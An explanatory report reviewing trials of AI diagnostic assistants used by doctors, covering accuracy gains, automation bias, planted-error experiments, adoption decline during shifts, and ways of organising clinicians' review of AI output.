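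Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant that doctors don't have to ask for help. It listens to the consultation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do while the doctor is still talking to the patient. It runs on GPT-4o and a smaller version of the same model, and can search more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each saw 20 simulated patients, played by a voice AI. For each patient, a computer randomly selected whether the doctor would see the assistant's suggestions. The study simulated primary care, not emergency care, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

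The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses per patient. After adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis listed was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer.

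This result is better than that of the first GPT-4 trial, but the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, whereas Goh and colleagues let theirs use any normal reference. Some of the 12 points may therefore come from having any help at all. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' listed affiliations, though the researchers published their data and three outside doctors marked the diagnoses without knowing who had seen the suggestions.

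The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those 51 (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake. In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background with its suggestions hidden. It was wrong in 47 of them, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40%). A good part of the agreement therefore comes from cases that mislead both doctors and the model. The gap of about 17 points could be due to overreliance or chance.

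For consultants, the most interesting result is that the benefit depended on the case and the doctor. With the assistant, doctors did about 44 points better in the hardest quarter of cases but about 8 points worse in the easiest quarter. The weakest quarter of doctors gained about 35 points, while the strongest quarter gained roughly nothing. This is what one would expect if the assistant mostly supplied diagnoses that a good doctor already had.

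The way the researchers measured difficulty exaggerates the pattern. They called a case hard if doctors without the assistant got it wrong, but each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If three doctors happened to miss an average case, it counted as one of the hardest, and the next doctors would probably have done better on it with or without help. The ranking of doctors has the same problem, since it rests on about nine unassisted consultations each. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat both findings as hypotheses.

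Certification doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Prof. Valmed, a language-model system for doctors, received the European CE mark in March 2025, which allows its maker to sell it for medical use. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial called ALLIANCE, which RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported in September. They gave three published cases of unusual rheumatic diseases to 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The doctors without Prof. Valmed could use any resource except language models, according to the trial registration that Syfrah republishes.

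Every doctor first gave a diagnosis without help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct first diagnoses then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. But the doctors with Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

The trial was too small to be sure that doctors were equally accurate with Prof. Valmed, though the same accuracy in less than half the time would be very welcome in an emergency department. With about 246 answers, a rough calculation puts the uncertainty in the accuracy difference at 12 percentage points either way, so Prof. Valmed could have made the doctors noticeably worse or better. The trial also used only three cases, which is very few. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, which is what a system would get if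 it reliably solved one of the three and never the other two.

RheumNow reports that the doctors who used Prof. Valmed were overconfident, with average confidence of 57% and accuracy of 33%. But the doctors who used ordinary resources were also overconfident, and according to Yesil Science the groups' confidence did not differ significantly. Looking something up seems to make doctors overconfident, whether or not the source is an AI.

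### When doctor and AI together do worse than the AI

The trials differ in what they measured, but each allows the same comparison between doctors without AI, doctors with it and the AI alone.

| Trial | Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, diagnosis | Median score for reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-4, management | Average score for decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
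| Live consultation assistant | Right diagnosis among three | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from doctors in either group |
| ALLIANCE | First diagnosis right | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In none of them did doctors with AI clearly beat the AI alone. This is common outside medicine too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. Let *H* be the average performance of people alone, *A* that of the AI alone and *C* that of the two combined. The paper separates two standards that are easy to confuse. The combination augments people if *C* > *H*. It has synergy only if it also beats the AI, so that *C* is greater than both *H* and *A*. To compare experiments with different scales, the researchers divided the difference by the spread of the scores, *s*:

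*g* = (*C* − max(*H*, *A*)) / *s*.

People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did a little worse than whichever of the two was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as spotting a fake review or classifying an image. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most used older kinds of AI and participants who weren't doctors, so the exact figure is weak evidence of how a consultant would do with a current model.

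The reason for the pattern is fairly simple, and the earlier calculation from the Zhejiang figures can illustrate it. In 100 patients, the model would correct about 32 of a junior doctor's errors and contradict 10 correct diagnoses, against 8 and 15 for the consultant. Suppose the doctor accepts a share *r* of the right corrections and a share *q* of the wrong ones. The number of correct diagnoses then changes by

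32*r* − 10*q* for the junior doctor, and 8*r* − 15*q* for the consultant.

If both doctors accept 40% of the model's corrections, right or wrong, the junior doctor gains about nine correct diagnoses and the consultant loses about three. If both accept 60% of the right corrections and 20% of the wrong ones, the junior doctor gains 17 and the consultant gains two. The junior doctor benefits almost regardless of judgement, but the consultant benefits only if he or she is nearly twice as likely to accept a right correction as a wrong one. This ratio has to be higher if the consultant and the model tend to be misled by the same patients, because the model then offers fewer corrections. With four fewer right corrections and four fewer wrong ones, the consultant would have to be more than 2.75 times as likely to accept a right one.

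Senior doctors may well meet that standard. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI work best when the people are better than the AI, which suggests that people who know a task well also know when to ignore a suggestion. But none of the trials above recruited enough emergency consultants to find out.

The illustration also shows why ALLIANCE and the first GPT-4 trial failed, apparently for different reasons. In ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed alone was no more accurate than doctors with ordinary resources, so doctors had little to gain from using it. In the GPT-4 trial, the model alone scored far above the doctors, but they still gained almost nothing from using it. A stronger model would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

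For a hospital choosing software today, the most important test is whether doctors do better with the AI than without it, since an AI can't examine the patient and nobody is proposing to let one run the department. Synergy, which means that doctors using the AI also do better than the AI alone, matters more for the argument about oversight. If doctors' changes to the AI's answers make those answers worse on average, their review is hard to defend as a safety check on diagnosis, though it may serve other purposes.

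### A randomised trial on real emergency patients

All of these doctors worked on simulated or written cases, with no patients waiting. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) reports a Swiss trial of Isabel Pro in four working emergency departments. Isabel Pro is an older kind of program, not generative AI. A doctor enters the patient's main features and gets back a list of conditions that could explain them.

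The trial was cluster-randomised with a crossover, which means that each department as a whole used the program for part of the trial and worked without it for the rest, in random order. Randomising individual patients would have been simpler, but a doctor who had just seen a useful list for one patient might remember it when treating the next without the program.

The patients had abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague problems such as general weakness. A longer list of possible diagnoses should help most with these complaints, because they have so many possible causes. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* describes how the researchers then followed the patients for 14 days, including those who went home, and recorded any later diagnosis for the same complaint. This follow-up avoids the weakness of most accuracy studies, which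 have little information about patients after discharge.

The trial found no benefit. According to Swissinfo, it included about 1,200 patients, and 18% of each group had signs of a problem with the quality of their diagnosis within two weeks. If the groups were about equal in size, the uncertainty in the difference between them is at least 4 percentage points either way. So the program probably did not cut the problems from 18% to 12%, but the trial could have missed a cut to 15%, or 30 fewer patients with problems in every 1,000.

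This result doesn't settle whether language models would help, because a current model is much more accurate than a program that matches symptoms to a list. But some of the reasons Isabel Pro failed would still apply. Part of the 18% must be cases in which the illness became apparent only after the patient had left, and no list of suggestions can prevent those. Doctors would also still have difficulty deciding within minutes which suggestions to pursue.

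### SHAKED, a language model on a working shift

The evaluation of SHAKED, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, is the closest thing to a test of how generative AI affects senior doctors' decisions in a live emergency department. A team at Rambam, a large hospital in Haifa, Israel, developed SHAKED under Shahar Shelly, the hospital's head of neurology. According to Hadar's (2026) Hebrew-language ynet article, *From Imagined Stroke to Suspected Abuse*, SHAKED combines the patient's history with new laboratory results, compares the patient with similar cases, suggests diagnoses and treatment, and helps decide who should be scanned first. It also displays on-screen alerts to doctors about patients who may soon deteriorate, even if their measurements looked acceptable at triage.

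The study compared two parallel units over four weeks. Doctors in one had access to SHAKED, and doctors in the other worked as usual. Syfrah (2025) republishes a registration from Rambam that appears to cover the same work. The registration classifies the study as observational and gives length of stay as the main outcome, along with the time taken by specialist consultations. Patients were not randomised, so sicker patients or more experienced doctors in one unit could hide a real effect or create a false one.

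*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), a study of 1,138 patients, reports an average stay of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but a difference of that size could be due to chance (*P* = 0.077). Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers recorded no adverse events.

Shelly's own account is more enthusiastic. In July 2026 he told Hadar that the system had already cut the time to admission by an hour and specialist consultations by 25 minutes. These figures may come from a later period, or from different patients, since they include the children's emergency department. But the evaluation, which found no change in length of stay, is the better guide for now because it had a comparison unit. Shelly also described a young woman who seemed to be having a stroke and whom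 SHAKED correctly diagnosed with gum disease. Her case can't show whether her doctors would have reached the same diagnosis an hour later without it.

The study can't show whether doctors' diagnoses improved. The registration lists the accuracy of those diagnoses as something to be assessed, but Yesil reports no result for it. An output that reviewers call appropriate may also have changed nothing if the doctor had already thought of it.

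### What 99 out of 100 says about safety

The evaluation followed DECIDE-AI, a set of reporting standards for the first small studies of AI advice in live care. Such studies test whether the software works with real data, whether staff use it and whether it makes obvious, frequent mistakes. SHAKED passed that test, but safety is much harder to establish, and the study was too small to do so.

If reviewers find one bad output in 100, the true rate of bad outputs could be from almost zero to about 5%. A random sample can also miss rare conditions. In the UK chest pain cohort, nine of 8,563 patients had a torn aorta, so 100 patients picked at random from that group would most likely include none, and a system that misses every torn aorta could still score 99 out of 100.

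The absence of adverse events has a similar limit. If each patient has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance of no harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a study with no events can only rule out higher rates than that. If half of the 1,138 patients were in the unit with SHAKED, the study can only rule out harm rates above 3/569, or about one patient in 190. If doctors opened SHAKED for only half of those patients, the threshold is about one in 95. The American review of diagnostic error estimated that misdiagnosis leads to death in about one emergency department visit in 500. If SHAKED had added as many deaths again, this study would probably have been too small to detect the increase.

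A report of "no adverse events" in a four-week study should not reassure a hospital much, because a trial would need to follow many thousands of patients after they go home to detect rare harm.

### Why doctors stopped opening it

Yesil reports that doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, which is the most useful result for anyone planning oversight. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72 [0.62 to 0.83]).

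Odds are not the same as probability, so an example helps show the effect over a whole shift. Suppose a doctor opens SHAKED for 60% of patients at the start, which is odds of 1.5. If the odds fall by a factor of 0.72 each hour, after four hours they are 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.40, which means 29% of patients. After eight hours, they are about 0.11, or 10%. The starting point is invented and the decline may not have been this regular, so these figures only indicate the rough scale. In this example, a hospital that relied on SHAKED to catch errors late in a night shift would have had doctors who didn't open it for most patients.

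Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but time on shift doesn't measure tiredness. Later in a shift, a doctor may have more patients at once, or may mostly be finishing with patients whose diagnosis is already settled. Fatigue within a shift also can't explain why use fell from week to week, unless the shifts were getting longer. The weekly decline looks more like novelty wearing off, or like doctors learning that SHAKED's suggestions seldom added anything they didn't know. In the second case, using it less might have been sensible.

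Some evidence supports that reading. The odds that doctors used SHAKED were about three times as high when a radiology consultation was involved (2.98, interval 1.58 to 5.63), so they seem to have used it mainly for decisions where they found it worth the effort. The low use also makes the other results harder to interpret. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes for every patient whose doctor opened it, and doctors opened it for half of them, the average stay would fall by only ten minutes, which is hard to detect in a stay of nearly five hours.

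Clinicians can keep using a language model after it is introduced. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital, for all specialties and not just emergency care. After a one-month pilot, 1,028 people used it over five months, and more than half of the clinicians did so at least weekly. Weekly use is a lower standard than use for every patient, and the total of 14,910 conversations is only about three per person per month. Most of the use was for finding information, summarising records and drafting notes, which doctors would otherwise have to do by hand. A suggested diagnosis instead gives the doctor one more thing to read and check, which is easy to skip at the end of a shift.

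## Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

The doctors who stopped opening SHAKED late in a shift missed both its good and its bad suggestions. Doctors who use such a tool have to tell the two apart. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving doctors some wrong advice, and even experienced doctors have followed much of it in these experiments.

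### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Automation bias takes two forms. In one, a doctor acts on a wrong suggestion. Suppose a model suggests a strained muscle for the woman with chest pain, and the junior doctor sends her home although her second troponin has risen. In the other, the doctor fails to look for something the model didn't list. The model might list a heart attack and a clot in the lung, which are both reasonable, but leave out a torn aorta. The doctor sees no wrong suggestion to reject, and nobody measures the blood pressure in both arms.

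Omissions are harder to catch because they take more work to check. The doctor can check "strained muscle" against one blood result, but finding what a list or summary leaves out means taking the history again or reading the whole record, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

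Omissions are also common, at least in older models. Kornblith (2025) found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco left out clinically relevant information, mostly from the history or physical examination, and 42% contained made-up information. The average error was minor, scoring 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm.

A junior doctor may not know enough to see why a suggestion doesn't fit, and may not have a list of dangerous causes in mind to compare with the model's. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often than specialists did. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice named fluent answers and having no colleague nearby to ask as further risks. These are only opinions, but working without a colleague nearby is common on night shifts.

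Time pressure plausibly makes doctors less likely to notice AI errors, but this is less well tested. A hurried doctor may check a suggestion against one fact but is unlikely to reread the notes for what is missing. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), some participants had 45 seconds per case and others had no limit. But the two groups also saw different cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of the time limit.

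### The mammography experiment

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which predates most research on language models in hospitals. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82.3% of the time and inexperienced ones 79.7%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 45.5% for the very experienced radiologists and 19.8% for the inexperienced ones.

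The two groups differed by less than three points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when the suggestions were wrong. A department that looked only at cases where the AI was right might conclude that a junior doctor with AI is as good as a senior one.

The experiment had no group that read the mammograms without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the readers would have made anyway. Reading a mammogram also differs from diagnosing an emergency patient, whose doctor can ask another question or order another test. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to emergency care. The more useful finding is that experience reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

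### Language models with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six.

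Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the first group's cases contained no planted error. If those doctors matched the other group's 90.5% on the three unaltered cases, they were right in only about 62% of the altered ones, given their overall average of about 76%. Wrong advice therefore probably lowered their accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the cases where it appeared, though they still resisted it more often than not. They also had more than 12 minutes per case, and few emergency doctors have that long for checking.

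The comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. A simulation study of 223 health professionals, which Liu and colleagues cite, included a baseline without AI. Accuracy fell significantly below that baseline when the AI's recommendations were wrong.

Doctors don't necessarily get better at spotting AI mistakes as newer models make fewer of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw accuracy ratings and a traffic-light warning scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). The others had apparently missed errors they could have handled better if alerted to them.

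Errors planted by researchers may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Real errors often occur in cases that mislead doctors even without the AI's suggestion, as in the Madrid trial by Cusacovich and colleagues. Studies therefore exaggerate automation bias when they attribute to it every case in which a doctor gives the same wrong answer as the AI.

People don't always reject a suggestion they doubt. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, 59 nurses and nine physicians judged recommendations for fictional primary care patients. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, but still accepted 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%). They also rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true rejection rates are probably a little lower. Participants had good reason to be wary, because more than half of the recommendations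 were wrong and they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right. The researchers recruited them through a paid survey panel and didn't verify their qualifications, so the study is weak evidence about consultants.

A wrong label can also distort what doctors conclude from a patient's response to treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided how many doses of an effective drug to give patients, some of whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Their attitude to AI and their view of its reliability made no difference. This is worrying for emergency care because watching how a patient responds is one of the main ways doctors discover that a first diagnosis was wrong.

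### Errors in discharge papers and research summaries

The most relevant trial took place in a working paediatric emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the medRxiv preprint from October 2026 that reported it. The researchers randomised 153 children who were going home. Staff either assembled a child's discharge papers from standard templates or reviewed a draft written by a language model on the hospital's own computers, with a clinician doing the review. The analysis included 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

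The clinicians removed 18 of 22 additions that the record didn't support, but they corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A likely reason is that an invented rash stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child and remembers that there wasn't one, whereas a wrong expansion of the doctor's own shorthand reads as well as the right one. For example, "NAD" after an examination can mean "no abnormality detected" or "no acute distress". The second is a much weaker statement, since a child can look comfortable and still have an abnormal abdomen, but a hurried reader could easily miss the substitution.

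Reviewers in this trial rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as seriously consequential, and families understood the information about equally well in both groups. Still, the clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions uncorrected, so a hospital that measured oversight by counting edits would have mistakenly thought the review was thorough.

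Editing can also remove good material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 patient cases. Notes the physicians produced with the AI's help scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, slightly below the AI's unedited drafts (4.34) but above notes written entirely by hand (4.03).

Doctors have even less to go on when an AI summarises research, because they can't check the summary against their memory of the patient. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) studied 20 emergency and trauma doctors at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts that GPT-5 had written. Half contained false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they read and 23 of the 40 false ones.

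Doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one (78% against 58%). The confidence interval for this ratio, 0.98 to 1.85, just includes 1, so they may not have been able to tell the two apart at all. If half of the abstracts in circulation were true, one that a doctor was willing to act on would have only a 57% chance of being true. True and false abstracts received similar ratings for accuracy, precision and structure, and doctors tended to act on those they rated highly on all three.

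This was a small survey about intentions, and a doctor might look up the original paper before changing a patient's treatment. Blaming the doctors for missing a false result would also be unfair, because they saw only an abstract, and a well-written invention contains no sign that it is false. The study does show that reading a summary carefully can't replace checking the source.

### Whether explanations help

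Doctors might catch more errors if the model showed its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The second saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

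| What the radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges in the last two columns arise because the researchers separated cases with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one. For the list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave its first diagnosis.)

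Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors to recognise the model's errors. Their data support this in comparison with a list of diagnoses, but not with a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They benefited more partly because they followed right suggestions more often, and partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%). Among patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant benefit. But this analysis left out the cases in which the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

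The result for lists could be important for emergency departments, because doctors usually want a ranked list from a diagnostic assistant, and the Boston experiment tested one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses make a list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others, which would be the second form of automation bias. However, GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients in the list format and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages come from a few cases that partly differ between the two formats. Some of those seven may have been cases that most radiologists would get wrong in the same way anyway.

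A Chinese study of rare blood diseases is less encouraging about explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to diagnose five patients each, first alone, then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and then with the model's reasoning too. The list helped the less experienced physicians, but the reasoning added no significant benefit. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, whether or not they saw the reasoning.

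Yu and colleagues describe this as the model misleading physicians, but their measure combines "stayed the same" with "got worse". A physician who started with a wrong diagnosis and received a useless list would count as misled, although the list did no harm. The study is better evidence that reasoning doesn't make up for a bad list than that bad lists mislead physicians.

Liu and colleagues also cite research in which explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. This happens partly because a model can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The argument also may not reflect how the model reached that answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim the doctor can quickly check, such as a troponin value or the time of a scan.

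### Evidence that doctors don't simply copy

The strongest evidence that doctors don't simply copy AI comes from outpatient clinics in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists. Two thirds first spent a few minutes with a chatbot, which took a history and gave the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests.

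If the specialists had copied these reports, their notes on patients who had used the chatbot should have differed from their notes on patients who hadn't. The researchers tried to train a program to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect; *P* = 0.81). The two sets also didn't differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment.

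Doctors in this trial treated real patients, unlike those in the trials with planted errors, so its results deserve considerable weight. They make wholesale copying unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about occasional errors, because a specialist who accepted one wrong diagnosis in every 20 patients would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds reading each report. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably had some influence.

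Doctors can also trust a system too little. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined an assistant in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Clinicians reported losing confidence in it when its responses didn't fit the situation, and many of its beneficial recommendations went unused. If a hospital constantly warned its staff about AI errors, they might also lose confidence in the system and ignore beneficial recommendations.

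### How good does the checking have to be?

Whether a doctor's review improves on the AI's answers depends on how many wrong answers the doctor corrects and how many right answers the doctor changes to wrong ones. The calculation in the previous section started from the doctor's own diagnosis, but here the doctor starts from the AI's suggestion, as a busy doctor may do.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI suggests a diagnosis for 1,000 patients and is right about 800. Doctors accept 95% of the right suggestions, which gives 760 correct diagnoses. They reject 40% of the 200 wrong ones, or 80, and find the right diagnosis for half of those, which adds 40. The total is 800, the same as the AI would have achieved alone. If the doctors reject 70% of the wrong suggestions, they correct 70 instead of 40, and the total rises to 830.

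In general, let *a* be the share of patients for whom the AI is right, *r* the share of right suggestions that doctors accept, *j* the share of wrong ones they reject and *c* the share of those rejections that lead to the right diagnosis. The share of patients with a correct final diagnosis is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*jc*,

and this is higher than *a* only when

*jc* > *a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *a*).

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.2, or 0.2, so the doctors have to correct more than one in five of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctors still reject 5% of its right suggestions, they have to correct more than 95% of its errors. A better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so the same standard of checking can go from helpful to harmful:

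| Correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients | AI alone | Doctors reject 40% of wrong suggestions | Doctors reject 70% of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80% | 800 | 800 | 830 |
| AI right in 90% | 900 | 875 | 890 |
| AI right in 95% | 950 | 913 | 920 |

Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted about 84% of the AI's correct recommendations and rejected 50% of its wrong ones. The AI was right only 48% of the time. If participants had also found the right answer for half of the wrong recommendations they rejected, they would have been right about 5 percentage points more often than the AI alone. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would have made them right about 8 points less often than the AI alone.

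The calculation assumes that every time a doctor rejects a right suggestion, the final diagnosis is wrong, although some doctors would order another test and come back to the AI's answer. If that happened in half of the 40 such cases in the first example, the total would be 820 correct diagnoses. The calculation also assumes that doctors behave the same way however good the AI is, but they might well learn to trust a better one. If they accepted 99% of right suggestions from the AI that is right 95% of the time, even the less careful doctors would get back to about 950.

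The most important assumption is that all errors matter equally. Suppose the 40 diagnoses that the doctors corrected were heart attacks and lung clots that the AI had missed, while the 40 they changed from right to wrong were cases of reflux that led to an unnecessary scan. The total would still be 800, but the patients would be much better off. Doctors' review is therefore easier to defend if they concentrate on dangerous errors.

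### Losing the ability to check

Doctors could also correct a smaller share of errors over time if they get less practice at diagnosing without help. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and concerns image-recognition software rather than a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI. After AI became routine in their other examinations, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

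This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some or all of the fall. The software seems to help while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of skill would matter when the system was unavailable or missed something the doctor would once have seen.

Liu and colleagues distinguish this loss from what they call "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have learned to reason for themselves. Their example is a student who asks a language model to list the causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell heart problems from lung problems. The danger is plausible, but the direct evidence is mostly correlations between heavy AI use and weaker critical thinking, which may arise because students who already find reasoning difficult use AI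 more.

The relative fall in the colonoscopy study was roughly a fifth. If the doctors in the illustration became that much worse at finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, they would correct 32 errors instead of 40, and the total would fall from 800 to 792. Never-skilling could do more damage, because a doctor who hasn't learned how a torn aorta presents is less likely to reject "strained muscle" in the first place.

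## How can oversight be organised during a shift?

A doctor's review can make an AI's answers better or worse, so a hospital has to decide when doctors see the output and what they should do with it. Researchers have tested four arrangements, none of them in an emergency department.

| Arrangement | When the doctor sees the AI's output | Main test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor commits first | After writing down a diagnosis and plan | Randomised trial with 70 doctors and written cases |
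| Alerts only | When the AI finds a problem in the notes | Randomised trial with 9,691 patients in Kenyan primary care |
| Approval before release | Before the patient receives any advice | Randomised study with actors playing 60 cases |
| Live supervision | While the AI is talking to the patient | 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic, with no comparison group |

### The doctor commits first

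The junior doctor could write a differential and plan for the woman with chest pain before opening the AI's list. This should reduce the influence of a wrong suggestion, and it leaves a record of what the doctor thought without help.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a customised GPT-4 and the vignettes from the first GPT-4 trial. Nearly all the doctors worked in internal medicine. Forty-three of them answered each case with ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It returned five diagnoses, seven next steps and a table comparing its answers with theirs, which they could then revise. The other 27 doctors had the AI's analysis from the start.

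Doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice scored 82%, and those who saw the advice first scored 85%. That difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who committed first scored about 9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). However, the AI alone scored about 90% and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors saw little bad advice, and the trial can't show whether committing first protects them from it.

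The doctors who committed to an answer first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

They took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group, but this difference could also be due to chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of doctors working with language models and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes. The interval ran from about 4 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost, which is too wide to be useful for planning a shift.

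In a crowded department, the most likely failure is that doctors skip the first step. Six of the 43 doctors didn't follow the procedure for every case, even with a researcher available to help. A doctor with eight patients might type "chest pain, cause unclear" just to see the AI's list.

The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's preprint, reports that the AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

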